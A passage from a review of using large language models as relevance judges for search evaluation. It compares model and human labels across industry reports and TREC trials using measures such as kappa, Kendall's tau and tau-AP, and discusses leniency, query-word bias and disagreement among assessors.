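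This is a good answer to critics who count every departure from human labels as an error by the model, but it doesn't settle what happens when searchers disagree. Suppose ten people type the same query, and seven prefer page A while three prefer page B. A judge that always picks A agrees with 70% of them. One that picks at random, choosing A 70% of the time and B 30%, reproduces the split but agrees with searchers only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time on average. Choosing a prompt by its agreement with searchers therefore favours the judge that always gives the majority's answer, however many people contributed feedback.

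Bing's descriptions of need reduce this problem. If the three who preferred B meant something different by the query, their descriptions may show this, and the model can give them a different label. But queries sampled from everyday traffic have no descriptions, and Thomas and colleagues expect labels for them to be less accurate. Each pair of query and page then gets a single label for everyone who typed the query.

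Searchers' feedback has other limits, which the Microsoft group discussed in 2026. Experts and novices can judge quality differently, as can people from different demographic groups, so the feedback represents only the kinds of people who gave it. It also becomes outdated as search products change. Individuals aren't fully consistent either. In one study that Thomas and colleagues cite, judges who saw two nearly identical documents for the same information need gave them the same judgment only 76–85% of the time.

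### Canva and Valence

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025), a paper by academic and industry researchers, examines how LLM-based evaluations go wrong. Its case studies include two companies that used LLMs in ways that avoid collecting human labels for each result.

Canva, which makes design software, wanted to test search over private files that its developers may not read. An LLM generates a file, one or more queries that a user might enter to find it again, and other files that resemble it closely or hardly at all. Anonymised statistics about real users determine what the files and queries are like. Canva knows the correct file from the start, so nobody has to judge relevance, and it can rerun the same test after every change to the search engine. It then tests the changes that pass in experiments with real users. Canva considers the synthetic stage sufficient without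 people as long as its results agree in direction with those later experiments. The search engine under test contained no LLM. Since every query has exactly one correct file, the test can't represent two users who enter the same query but want different things. This is suitable for finding a known file again, but wouldn't be for most web queries.

Valence offers AI coaching for problems at work, so its LLM judge scores conversations instead of search results. The judge follows a scoring guide that subject experts adapted to coaching. Using an LLM means human reviewers don't have to read confidential sessions. Valence found that LLM scores could be inflated relative to human scores, because models tend to favour text from models in their own family. It now uses separate models for coaching and scoring, and calibrates the scoring model against human-labelled conversations. Neither case study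 includes agreement figures or information on how far human raters differed.

### Later reports from search and shopping companies

Pinterest trained a language model to grade search results so that it could measure the effect of changes to its search engine. Wang, Whitworth and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest*, fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa on about 2.6 million human labels with a five-grade scale. The model is small enough to label 150,000 results in half an hour on one graphics processor. It gave the same grade as a human annotator for 73.7% of results and came within one grade for 91.7%. The team also ranked queries by how well the search engine had served them, once using the model's labels and once using human labels. The two rankings had a tau of 0.65 in the United States, but only 0.48 in France and 0.47 in Germany, where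 the model had fewer training examples in the local language.

Cheap labels let Pinterest sample more queries, and do so more carefully. Its experiments can now detect a change in relevance of 0.25% or less, whereas the limit used to be 1.3% to 1.5%. But Wang and colleagues mention in a footnote that they still use human labels when an experiment changes the relevance ranking model itself, to avoid potential bias.

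Pinterest's model scores each of the five grades, and the team keeps only the grade with the highest score. Training on millions of labels from many annotators could in principle teach such a model something about where annotators disagree, and it might then give two grades similar scores, but keeping only the top grade discards that information.

Apple fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on the App Store's human relevance judgments and tested it on judgments it had held back (Christakopoulou, Patel and colleagues, *Scaling Search Relevance*, 2026). The model's F1 score, which combines how many of its labels are correct with how many of the human labels it recovers, was 0.80, compared with 0.38 for a model ten times the size without the fine-tuning. Apple then had the small model produce millions of labels and added them to the data that trains the App Store's ranker. In a worldwide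 experiment, the share of searches leading to a download rose by 0.24%, with the largest gains on rare queries, for which Apple has few clicks to learn from. The experiment is good evidence that the labels help the ranker but weaker evidence of the labels' own quality, since a label can be useful for training without matching what any particular user thinks.

Walmart's sponsored search also trains on LLM labels, which agreed with human ones 89.1% of the time according to *Scaling Dense Retrieval with LLM-Annotated Training Data* (2026). The largest errors were in the borderline grades, where people would probably also disagree most with each other.

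An Amazon team working on a shopping app in India that had no dedicated annotators wanted to know whether having an LLM rewrite customers' queries, many of which mixed Hindi and English, would improve the results. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) used human labels for 100 queries to correct LLM labels for about 8,400 others. In its simplest form, the correction subtracts the LLM's overestimate on the small set from its figure for the large set. If the LLM labels 80% of results relevant in the large set, and 78% in the small set where people label 70% relevant, the estimate for the large set drops by 8 points to 72%. The method identified the better of two ways to rewrite queries, and a live experiment confirmed the choice.

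Divekar and Majumder also tested the method on a public set of Amazon shopping queries, where LLM labels alone gave clearly biased estimates. For this test they kept only products that annotators had marked as exact matches or irrelevant, and dropped substitutes and complements as ambiguous. That removed many of the products on which shoppers would be likely to differ. Even when the correction brings the average score back to the human level, it can't recover a difference of opinion about a single product.

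### Human baselines and private data

Pinterest's 73.7% and Apple's 0.80 are hard to interpret because both reports compare models with human labels, but not human annotators with each other on the same items. Pinterest's model is about as good as a person if two annotators would give the same grade 75% of the time, but much worse if they would agree 90% of the time.

*KuaiSearch* (2026), a shopping search dataset with human labels, does report a baseline for human agreement. Three annotators gave the same label in 93% of cases, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89, whereas pairs of academics in Parry and colleagues' study never got above 0.44, with NIST's labels included. The shopping annotators had worked on e-commerce search and trained on detailed guidelines, so some of their agreement probably reflects shared rules about what counts as a match, which shoppers don't follow. When the annotators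 disagreed, the team took a majority vote or, for serious disagreements, had them discuss the case and label it again, so the final label doesn't show that they had disagreed.

Outsiders can't check most of these company results. Walmart's data are proprietary, and Bing's searcher feedback and best prompts are private. Researchers therefore can't use Bing's 2.5 million pairs to find out how often searchers with the same query preferred different pages, or whose preferences the model's labels matched.

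## Trials of language-model judges inside TREC

The prompts and labels from TREC's trials of LLM judges are public, so outsiders have been able to check the results in a way that isn't possible with Bing's. The trials began in 2024. They followed a range of arrangements that Faggioli and colleagues had set out a year earlier:

- Human judgment: people do all the judging, with simple aids such as highlighted search terms.
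- AI assistance: people judge, but an LLM does part of the work, such as summarising each document.
- Human verification: an LLM proposes a grade and a person accepts or rejects it, or a person chooses between the grades of two LLMs.
- Full automation: an LLM does all the judging.

Faggioli and colleagues worried that people checking a model's grades might not notice its biases. They also doubted that several models could stand in for several people, because many LLMs learn from very similar web text and their judgments may be highly correlated. As one remedy, they suggested training models on different kinds of users, so that each would judge from a particular group's point of view. TREC's 2024 trial covered human judgment, a form of human verification and full automation, but it used only one model.

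### UMBRELA on the Deep Learning tracks

That model ran inside UMBRELA, which a team at the University of Waterloo built with Craswell of Microsoft because Bing had released no software. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) describe it in *UMBRELA*, a name that stands for "UMbrela is the Bing RELevance Assessor". The prompt contains the Deep Learning track's four grade definitions, the query and the passage. It tells the model to work in steps:

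1. Consider the intent behind the search.
2. Measure how well the passage matches a likely intent.
3. Measure how trustworthy the passage is.
4. Weigh these considerations and decide on a final grade.

The model sees no graded examples, runs at temperature 0, and returns only the final grade, without any reasoning. The prompt gives it no way to record that a query has two likely intents. Parry and colleagues' annotators could not tell whether "dog day afternoon meaning" referred to the phrase or the film. The model has to give one grade for this query, and the grade doesn't show which reading it used.

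Upadhyay and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to regrade the passages that NIST's assessors had judged for the 2019 to 2023 tracks. When systems were ranked by nDCG@10 under each set of labels, the tau between the two rankings was 0.89, 0.94, 0.93, 0.87 and 0.91 for the five years. Agreement on individual grades was much lower, with a kappa between 0.31 and 0.37.

The ranking depended surprisingly little on which model did the grading. In *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, Farzi and Dietz (2025) ran the same prompt on other models. On the 2019 track, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached a tau of 0.894, compared with 0.893 for GPT-4o, although its kappa was only 0.11 against GPT-4o's 0.36. Even FLAN-T5-large, a model with under a billion parameters and a kappa of 0.05, reached a tau of 0.86. A tau near 0.9 is therefore no proof that a judge grades passages as NIST's assessors do. Still,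 a judge can be too poor to rank systems well, as FLAN-T5-large's tau fell to 0.72 on the 2020 track.

### The 2024 retrieval-augmented generation track

The Deep Learning labels had been public for some time when GPT-4o regraded the passages, so the model might have seen some of those labels in training. TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) avoided this problem by using an LLM judge while the evaluation was under way. In RAG, a search system finds passages and an LLM writes an answer from them. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) covers only the search step.

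The track had 301 topics, which the organisers took from Bing's logs shortly before the July 2024 deadline. They preferred questions that call for long answers, such as "why disability insurance is a smart investment". Nineteen teams, including the organisers, submitted 77 runs over a collection of 113.5 million passages. The organisers pooled the top 20 passages from the runs and had them labelled in four ways:

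| Condition | What NIST's assessor saw | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | The whole pool | 27 |
| Manual with filtering | Only passages that UMBRELA had graded 1 or higher, without the grades | 29 |
| Manual with post-editing | Only passages that UMBRELA had graded 1 or higher, grouped by grade | 30 |
| Fully automatic | Nothing, as UMBRELA did all the grading | 301 |

No topic appeared in more than one of the three conditions with assessors. UMBRELA graded all 301 topics, so Upadhyay and colleagues could compare its ranking of the runs with the assessors' ranking on the same topics. They scored the runs with nDCG at two depths and Recall@100, the share of the known relevant passages that a run returns in its first 100 results. The table gives tau for scores averaged over topics and, in parentheses, the mean of the taus calculated for each topic separately.

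| UMBRELA compared with | nDCG@20 | nDCG@100 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | 0.890 (0.553) | 0.944 (0.767) | 0.929 (0.829) |
| Manual with filtering | 0.885 (0.616) | 0.922 (0.783) | 0.931 (0.873) |
| Manual with post-editing | 0.867 (0.718) | 0.943 (0.829) | 0.919 (0.880) |

The 77 runs make 2,926 pairs, so a tau of 0.890 means that UMBRELA and the assessors put about 160 pairs in opposite orders. On a single topic they differed on more than a fifth of the pairs, but most of these differences cancelled out over 27 topics. When Upadhyay and colleagues drew random sets of nine topics from the 27, the mean tau for nDCG@20 was 0.77.

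The values for the two deeper measures are higher partly because of the pooling. Many passages between ranks 21 and 100 were never in the pool. These count as not relevant under both sets of labels, so the two sets automatically match on them. nDCG@20 is the stricter test and is closer to how RAG systems use search results.

From these results, Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's labels "can replace fully manual assessments" for comparing runs in a TREC-style evaluation. Soboroff, a co-author, had argued against fully automatic labels. The claim doesn't extend to single topics, where the correlations are much weaker. Even for whole runs, the study doesn't compare two human assessors, and Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that they had neither the money nor the time to have a second person judge the same topics. The nearest comparisons are the 0.938 that Voorhees found between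 human label sets and the 0.897 that Parry and colleagues found, both on other collections. UMBRELA's 0.890 is close to the lower figure, so it may have differed from NIST's assessors about as much as another person would have.

### Whether assistance helped

Filtering cut the number of passages that assessors had to read by about 40%. Because people had made the final decisions, Upadhyay and colleagues expected the assisted labels to produce rankings of runs closer to the fully manual rankings than UMBRELA's labels did. They found no obvious difference, and concluded that paying people to work with the model had no clear benefit over using the model alone.

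The design made any benefit from assistance hard to detect. UMBRELA's labels and the fully manual labels covered the same 27 topics, but the assisted labels covered different ones. Changing the topics alters the ranking of runs even when the assessor stays the same, so the comparison put the assisted labels at a disadvantage. They may have been better than UMBRELA's labels without producing a higher tau.

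The single-topic figures suggest that assistance also changed how people judged. For nDCG@20, UMBRELA's mean tau with assessors rose from 0.553 in the fully manual condition to 0.616 with filtering and 0.718 with post-editing. Some of this rise was inevitable, because assessors in the assisted conditions never saw the passages UMBRELA rejected and so could not disagree with those rejections. Post-editing used the same filter and added only the model's grades, so the further rise probably comes from assessors anchoring on those grades. The topics also differed between conditions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, it would reduce disagreement between assessors, because two people who start from the same suggested grade will tend to agree more than they would without it.

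### Where the assessors were stricter

In the fully manual condition, an average pool held 332 passages. NIST's assessors gave a 2 or 3 to 84 of them, and UMBRELA to 110. The widest gap was in the number of 0s, with 172 from the assessors and 108 from UMBRELA. Across the 27 topics, UMBRELA gave the top grade, 3, to 384 passages that the assessors graded 2, more than the 263 that both graded 3. The track's definitions allowed a partial or complete answer for either grade, and the only added requirement for a 3 was that the passage be dedicated to the query.

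Upadhyay and colleagues attribute part of UMBRELA's leniency to inferences that an assessor would not accept. For a topic on what change Marius made in the Roman empire, UMBRELA gave a 3 to a passage of quiz-style clues that described Marius without naming him, and the assessor gave it a 0. For a topic on how to dispose of electronic devices, UMBRELA gave a 3 to a passage about recycling batteries and light bulbs, which the assessor also rejected. An assessor was more lenient than UMBRELA on a query about cancer rates on "the east coast", giving a 3 to a passage about cancer among people of Eastern European Jewish descent. UMBRELA gave that passage a 0, and the researchers agreed with the 0.

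The last case looks like a mistake, but in the batteries case people could reasonably differ over what counts as an electronic device. A second assessor might have agreed with UMBRELA there, though the study cannot show how often that would have happened.

### A high tau with the wrong winners

The claim that language models can replace human assessors met several objections. Clarke and Dietz re-analysed the track's data and warned that a team could build the judge into its own system. Soboroff had earlier argued that a model's judgments cannot show that a system is better than the model itself. Another objection is that Kendall's tau gives no extra weight to the best systems.

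Suppose human labels rank 20 systems in alphabetical order, from A to T. A model's labels rank the first six D, E, F, A, B, C and leave the other 14 where they were. None of the humans' top three systems is in the model's top three. But only nine of the 190 pairs of systems have changed order (each of A, B and C with each of D, E and F), so tau is still 1 − 2 × 9/190, or 0.905. With 77 systems, the same reordering would leave tau at 0.99.

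A variant called tau-AP gives errors near the top more weight. It goes down the model's ranking and works out, for each system after the first, what share of the systems above it belong there:

$$\tau_{AP} = \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{C(i)}{i-1} - 1$$

Here $n$ is the number of systems, and $C(i)$ is the number of systems above rank $i$ that also rank above the system at rank $i$ under the human labels. In the example, tau-AP is 0.75. It would have been 0.95 if the same reshuffle had affected the last six systems instead of the first six.

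Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) applied this measure to GPT-4 labels in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*. They used the Deep Learning tracks of 2019 to 2023, for which an earlier project had used GPT-4 to label the queries that NIST's assessors left unjudged. With nDCG, tau between the human and GPT-4 rankings was 0.80 to 0.90, and tau-AP was 0.77 to 0.85. The drop from tau to tau-AP was larger with average precision, an older measure based on yes-or-no relevance, where tau was 0.62 to 0.85 and tau-AP was 0.49 to 0.72.

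They also used rank-biased overlap, weighted toward the top three or four systems. It is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. For rankings by nDCG, it was 0.97 for 2021 but only 0.54 for 2020, the year with the highest tau. For rankings by average precision, it fell as low as 0.11. The GPT-4 labels therefore identified the best systems much better in some years than in others, and tau reflected little of this variation.

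In 2020, 46 of the 59 runs changed position under nDCG, mostly by a few places. Across all the years and both measures, the largest falls were about 50 places.

Otero and colleagues also looked at significance tests, which researchers use to decide whether one system beats another by more than the luck of the queries. Among pairs of runs with no significant difference under human labels, 54% to 94% had one under GPT-4 labels when scored with nDCG. The GPT-4 labels covered many more queries (618 against 82 in 2023), which makes small differences easier to detect, but with equal numbers of queries the range was still 36% to 67%. The GPT-4 labels also missed 6% to 17% of the differences that were significant under human labels.

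These numbers reflect the queries as well as the judge, because the human and GPT-4 labels covered entirely different queries. Even if the same person judged two sets of queries, the sets would produce different system rankings and different pairs of systems that differ significantly. Otero and colleagues had no comparison between two human-judged sets, so they couldn't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the queries. Finding no significant difference under human labels also doesn't prove that two systems are equally good, especially with only 43 queries, as in 2019.

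*LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (2024), by Takehi and Sakai with Voorhees and Soboroff of NIST, provides better evidence on the falls in rank. They had a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 label the same documents, for the same topics, as TREC's assessors. On a 2004 collection and a later one about COVID-19, tau was about 0.95, but one system fell 22 places on the first and one fell 19 on the second. On TREC-8, tau was 0.79 and one of the 131 systems fell 99 places. A prompt based on Bing's raised the TREC-8 tau to 0.87, which would count as good agreement in many papers, but the largest fall was 75 places. An LLM judge can therefore badly misplace a system even when the queries are the same.

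### Spending human judgments where the model is unsure

Takehi and Sakai's own proposal, LARA, still uses human assessors but directs them to documents where the model's grade is uncertain. The model gives each document a probability for every grade. A human judgment is more likely to prevent an error when the two most probable grades are nearly tied than when one is clearly ahead.

This works only if the model's probabilities can be trusted, and Takehi and Sakai found that they were far from accurate. LARA therefore uses the human judgments to correct them as it goes along:

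1. A person judges the document on which the model seems least certain.
2. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) uses all the human labels so far to estimate how often people accept documents that the LLM gave a particular probability.
3. LARA recalculates its uncertainty about the remaining documents and chooses the next one.
4. When the budget runs out, LARA labels everything left with the likeliest grade after correction.

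For example, the LLM might give each document in a group a 70% chance of being relevant, while the assessor finds only 30% of those checked relevant. LARA would then label the unchecked ones not relevant. Documents to which the LLM gave 85% might actually have an even chance of being relevant, so the assessor would judge those next.

Takehi and Sakai tested this by hiding TREC's existing labels and revealing them as the simulated budget allowed. The table gives tau against the full set of labels for TREC-8, with the largest fall in rank in parentheses. With "random choice", people judge documents picked at random and the LLM labels the rest.

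| Share of pool judged by people | Ordinary pooling, people only | Random choice plus LLM | LARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 (about 1,360 documents) | 0.699 (88) | 0.789 (97) | 0.882 (50) |
| 1/16 (about 5,430) | 0.882 (22) | 0.797 (94) | 0.904 (20) |
| 1/2 (about 43,400) | 0.982 (6) | 0.898 (73) | 0.977 (9) |

LARA's advantage is largest when people judge only a small share of the pool. Once they judge half of it, ordinary pooling without a model does slightly better. The gain also depends on how biased the model is. On the 2004 collection, where the LLM alone reached a tau of 0.948, adding a sixteenth of the full human effort raised tau only to 0.960 and left the largest fall in rank at 22 places.

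These results are consistent with the 2024 track's finding that assistance brought no clear gain. The track's assessors reviewed everything UMBRELA had accepted, and nobody used their decisions to correct its other grades. The random-choice column shows that adding human labels does little if they go to the wrong documents and the model's bias stays in the remaining grades.

LARA treats one assessor's label as the truth, so its corrections bring the LLM's labels closer to the standards of the particular assessors TREC hired. People may well disagree about the documents for which the LLM's predictions are uncertain, but LARA collects only one human label for each. For documents without a human label, it keeps the most likely grade and discards the probabilities of the others.

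### TREC in 2025 and 2026

TREC kept using both human and language-model assessors in 2025. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) describe the second year of the RAG track in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*. That year's track used 105 "narratives" of several sentences each instead of short queries. Software composed them from clusters of related queries. One was about how sport affects society, with questions about athletes' pay, inclusion, business, equipment and training. Because no searcher had written the narratives, nobody could settle a disagreement about relevance by referring to their own need.

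GPT-4.1 models split each narrative into as many as ten parts, and people checked and edited the list. A passage received a 2 for covering one part, a 3 for two or three, and a 4 for four or more. Upadhyay and colleagues say this keeps assessors aligned. It probably does, because two people who care about different parts of a narrative now have to count parts from the same list. Any increase in agreement would come partly from the rules rather than from a shared view of what is useful.

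NIST's assessors judged 22 narratives and, for lack of time, only the three runs that each group had ranked highest. For the automatic labels, the organisers replaced UMBRELA's single model with five: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Qwen3 model and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The models received the same lists of parts as the assessors. Their prompt also included an instruction to lower the grade of a passage with irrelevant extra material. The overview's description of the human scale doesn't include this deduction.

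The results resembled those of 2024. Upadhyay and colleagues found that automatic and human scores ranked the 46 search runs very similarly overall, but less similarly on individual narratives. They call the automatic labels a reliable surrogate for human ones for evaluating whole runs.

The track also invited teams to submit relevance labels, which the organisers compared with NIST's. One of the organisers' own entries, TREC's *ensemble_umbrela1* (2025), took a majority vote over the labels from several variants of UMBRELA. The vote discards any disagreement among the variants. If three grade a passage 3 and two grade it 1, the file contains only the 3. Even if the file kept the split, it would be hard to interpret, since models with similar training may agree or disagree for reasons unrelated to how people would divide.

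By this time several tracks had chosen their own LLM judges, such as UMBRELA for RAG and ArgueEval for RAGTIME, a track on multilingual reports. According to a TREC proposal for a new track, Auto-Judge, there is little evidence that these judges are the best available. In Auto-Judge, teams can submit labels from competing judges for the runs of existing tracks. NIST included the track in its plans for 2026 as a test of automatic and partly automatic ways to assess the text that systems generate.

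NIST has not adopted the view that models can replace its assessors. In *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*, its report on the 2025 edition, Soboroff and Awad (2026) acknowledge that assessing generated answers takes a lot of work and that the resulting judgments can't be reused for new answers. They welcome work on automation but say it rests on the understanding that "evaluation requires human understanding and judgment".

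The same report calls relevance "inherently subjective" and defends test collections with Voorhees's finding that system rankings are stable. In RAGTIME, different people judge documents in different languages for the same topic, and Soboroff and Awad describe the resulting disagreement as noise. That description is reasonable when the goal is to rank systems, but it also means that TREC's human labels, against which all these language-model judges have been tested, were never meant to record how people disagree about a document.

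## Label-by-label comparisons with human assessors

Researchers treat TREC's labels as the correct answers when they test LLM judges, although each label records only one person's opinion of a passage. They have a model grade passages that an assessor has already graded, then count the matches and look for patterns in the mismatches.

### GPT-3.5 in early 2023

Faggioli and colleagues ran an early comparison of this kind. They gave GPT-3.5 1,000 documents from TREC-8, half of which the assessors had called relevant. The model gave the same answer for 90% of the documents that the assessors had rejected, but for only 47% of those they had accepted. When it regraded the passage pool of the 2021 Deep Learning track, it again missed more than half of what people had accepted:

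| | NIST: relevant | NIST: not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: relevant | 1,433 | 1,262 |
| GPT-3.5: not relevant | 1,994 | 6,139 |

Kappa between GPT-3.5 and the assessors was 0.26, half the 0.52 between two groups of people in the 1998 study that Thomas and colleagues used for comparison. The gap probably exaggerates how much worse the model was. The 1998 study used TREC-6, where Voorhees found an overlap of 0.33 between NIST's labels and the Waterloo team's, close to the 0.31 (1,433/4,689) between GPT-3.5 and the assessors. Documents that both sides easily reject raise kappa but not overlap, and the TREC-6 pool probably had more of them.

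Some mismatches were extreme. GPT-3.5 gave a 0 to 148 of the 1,086 passages that the assessors had graded 3. People might reasonably disagree over whether a passage deserves a 1 or a 2, but many of these 148 mismatches must be mistakes by either the model or the assessors.

### The LLMJudge challenge

Newer models and better prompts improved on these results, but not by much. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) reports on LLMJudge, a 2024 challenge in which eight teams submitted 42 sets of labels for the same 4,423 query-passage pairs. The pairs came from the 2023 Deep Learning track and covered 25 queries, including ten written by language models. The teams also received 7,263 human labels for other queries, which they could use as examples or training data.

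The table compares five of the submissions with NIST's assessors. For the two-grade kappa, grades of 2 and 3 count as relevant.

| Judge | Kappa, four grades | Alpha, four grades | Kappa, two grades | Tau | Passages graded 0 | Passages graded 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's assessors | | | | | 2,005 | 1,185 |
| UMBRELA with GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 2,335 | 857 |
| GPT-4o with graded examples | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 2,470 | 1,221 |
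| Llama 3 8B, Bing's prompt | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 1,115 | 1,216 |
| Llama 3 8B, four separate criteria | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 1,027 | 2,645 |
| FLAN-T5-large, checking for key facts | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 2,127 | 1,403 |

UMBRELA's four-grade kappa of 0.29 was the highest of the 42, and the 0.06 in the last row was the lowest. Alpha is much higher than kappa on the same labels because it gives partial credit for near misses. With only two grades there are no near misses, and UMBRELA's alpha and kappa are nearly equal, at 0.39 and 0.40. So an alpha of 0.49 from one paper and a kappa of 0.29 from another may describe the same performance.

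The judge with graded examples wasn't fine-tuned, though Rahmani and colleagues name it as having the best alpha and credit fine-tuning for the result. Another GPT-4o submission also had a slightly higher alpha, 0.502. Fine-tuning did help an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Trained on labels from earlier tracks, it reached a kappa of 0.28, almost the same as GPT-4o's.

As in the earlier trials, agreement on labels was a poor predictor of agreement on rankings. The Llama judge with Bing's prompt gave no 3s, while NIST's assessors gave 377, but the judge's tau was still 0.94. The judge with four criteria labeled more than twice as many passages relevant as the assessors did, and its tau was 0.95.

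People don't clearly do better than GPT-4o's two-grade kappa of 0.43. On the 2019 track, the academics in Parry and colleagues' study reached only 0.28 to 0.31 once NIST's labels were included. The two sets of passages differ, and the academics had no graded examples showing how NIST grades, so we can't conclude that GPT-4o agrees with NIST better than people do. But the figures do suggest that a good part of the disagreement would remain if a person replaced the model.

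One of the teams evidently thought the human labels were part of the problem. It used nine prompts to grade each passage and trained a classifier to turn the answers into a final grade. Where GPT-4o and the assessors differed, the team found GPT-4o's grades closer to what it expected, so it trained one version of the classifier on GPT-4o's labels and another on the human labels. The two versions agreed with NIST's assessors almost equally well, with kappas of 0.206 and 0.211.

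### Whether models are more generous than people

Several studies have found that LLM judges accept passages more readily than people do. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 4,222 passages from the 2021 and 2022 Deep Learning tracks, 33% of which NIST's assessors had accepted. The table shows the results per 100 passages for two of the models, both given the same short prompt. The counts are approximate because they are calculated from rounded percentages.

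| | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Model and assessor both accepted | 30 | 22 |
| Only the model accepted | 31 | 10 |
| Only the assessor accepted | 3 | 11 |
| Both rejected | 36 | 57 |

Claude 3 Opus accepted nearly half of the passages that the assessors had rejected. The assessors had also rejected nearly all the passages it rejected, but had accepted only about half of those it accepted. GPT-4o wrongly accepted about as many passages as it wrongly rejected. Most of the stronger models were closer to Claude 3 Opus than to GPT-4o, and Cohere's Command-R+ accepted as many as 84% of the passages.

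The prompt also affects how many passages a model judges relevant. GPT-4 accepted 57% of the passages when the prompt asked it to imagine writing a report, but only 31% when it had to explain its label.

GPT-4o accepted about 15% of the passages the assessors had rejected, so even GPT-4o would look generous on a pool with fewer relevant passages, like the model in the TREC-Robust experiment.

The proportion of relevant passages doesn't fully explain whether a model accepts more passages than people do. In TREC's 2024 RAG track, UMBRELA with GPT-4o accepted 110 passages in an average pool, while the assessors accepted 84. In the LLMJudge challenge, the same prompt and model accepted 857 passages, while the assessors accepted 1,185. The assessors accepted about a quarter of the passages in both cases. The queries were different, and the NIST assessors may have differed in strictness. Of the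 42 LLMJudge submissions, 28 accepted more passages than the assessors and 14 accepted fewer.

In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) tested models on whole Wikipedia articles that people had judged for an evaluation called INEX, and found both generous and strict ones. Llama 3.1 8B accepted at least 90% of the relevant articles, but also about 70% of the non-relevant ones that search systems had ranked highest. GPT-4o-mini accepted fewer than 20% of those non-relevant articles, but only 57% to 64% of the relevant ones. GPT-3.5 was also on the strict side in the early results, accepting 2,695 passages where the assessors accepted 3,427. Generosity is common among LLM judges, but a correction for it worked out on one model, prompt and collection could easily make another judge worse.

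### Matching words and matching reasons

Alaofi and colleagues read passages that only the models had accepted and noticed that many contained the words of the query without answering it. Passages that GPT-4o accepted and the assessor rejected contained 81% of the query's words on average, compared with 74% for passages that both accepted and 71% for those that both rejected.

To test whether the query words themselves caused the errors, they built passages of 100 random words and inserted the query at a random point. Any person would grade these passages 0, but GPT-4 with the short prompt graded about 26% of them 3. GPT-4o mostly avoided this error. They also inserted queries into real passages that both the assessor and the model had rejected. These misled most models more easily, although GPT-4 usually raised the grade only to 1, which still counts as not relevant on a two-grade scale.

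Kappa did little to reveal this weakness. Labels produced with the short prompt agreed with assessors' labels about as well as those from the longer prompts did, but the short prompt left the model considerably easier to fool. Alaofi and colleagues point out that matching words influence people too. But the weakness matters more in a model, because one model may label an entire collection.

Saha and colleagues dispute the importance of query words. They took non-relevant articles that the INEX systems had ranked in the top 100 and compared Llama's estimate of each article's relevance with its score from BM25, the word-matching method. The correlation was weak, at 0.26 in one year's collection and 0.28 in the next. But most of these highly ranked articles probably matched the query's words fairly well, and a correlation is hard to detect when nearly all the scores are high. The insertion tests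 are better evidence because they changed the query words and left the rest of the passage unchanged.

INEX assessors highlighted the relevant text in each article, so their work can also be used to check whether a model accepts a document for the same reasons as a person. Saha and colleagues asked models to select the relevant text too. In one set-up, the assessors had highlighted about 62% of the text that GPT-4.1-mini selected, and the model found about 72% of the text they had highlighted. Llama 3.1 8B often selected more than half of the article, which finds most of the relevant text but doesn't show much understanding of why it is relevant. Both models had particular trouble when only a small part of a long article was relevant. Two people wouldn't highlight exactly the same sentences either, so it's hard to say how far GPT-4.1-mini fell short of a person.

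### Queries on which disagreement concentrates

Models and assessors also disagree more on some queries than on others. Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, used labels from four models for the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks. They converted each query-passage pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, grouped similar pairs, and measured agreement within each group. They then looked for queries whose passages fell into several groups with very different levels of agreement.

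The ten worst queries from each year were mostly definition requests, policy questions, and ambiguous queries. On "Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation", models rejected passages about Medicare's coverage of two kinds of breathing machine, which the assessor had accepted. On "axon terminals", some models accepted passages about terminals in finance. On "nonconformity in earth science", they missed geology passages because they took nonconformity to mean social opposition. On "wind turbine installation cost", they sometimes accepted only passages that gave a figure, while the assessor also accepted more descriptive ones.

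Mohtadi and Demartini treat these as systematic failures by the models. That must be right for the passages about finance, but it is less obvious for the Medicare query, where the models apparently required a definition while the assessor accepted an account of what Medicare pays for. Each query had only one assessor, so an unusual reading by that person would also produce a cluster of disagreements. Some of the variation may also be chance, because the method measures the gap between a query's best and worst groups, and agreement in a group of a few passages can be very high or low by luck.

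GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 mostly erred on these queries by missing relevant passages, another exception to LLM judges' general tendency to be lenient. A search team could use the pattern without settling who was right, by assigning the definitional and ambiguous queries to people and the rest to a model.

### Experts re-judge the podcast labels

Another way to find out who was right is to show the disputed documents to someone else. *Revisiting Human-vs-LLM judgments using the TREC Podcast Track* (Mansour, Culpepper and colleagues, 2026) did this with podcast recordings that TREC used in 2020 and 2021. Software transcribed the recordings, with errors, and cut them into two-minute segments that could begin mid-sentence. Each year had 50 topics, and one assessor judged each topic.

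The researchers had five models (GPT-4o and smaller models from the Mistral, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families) regrade all 18,284 pairs of topic and segment. They tried three prompts on a tenth of the pairs and kept the one whose labels agreed best with TREC's. That prompt told the models to be strict. Because assessors had not used TREC's top two grades consistently, the researchers merged them before comparing labels, which left a scale of 0 to 3.

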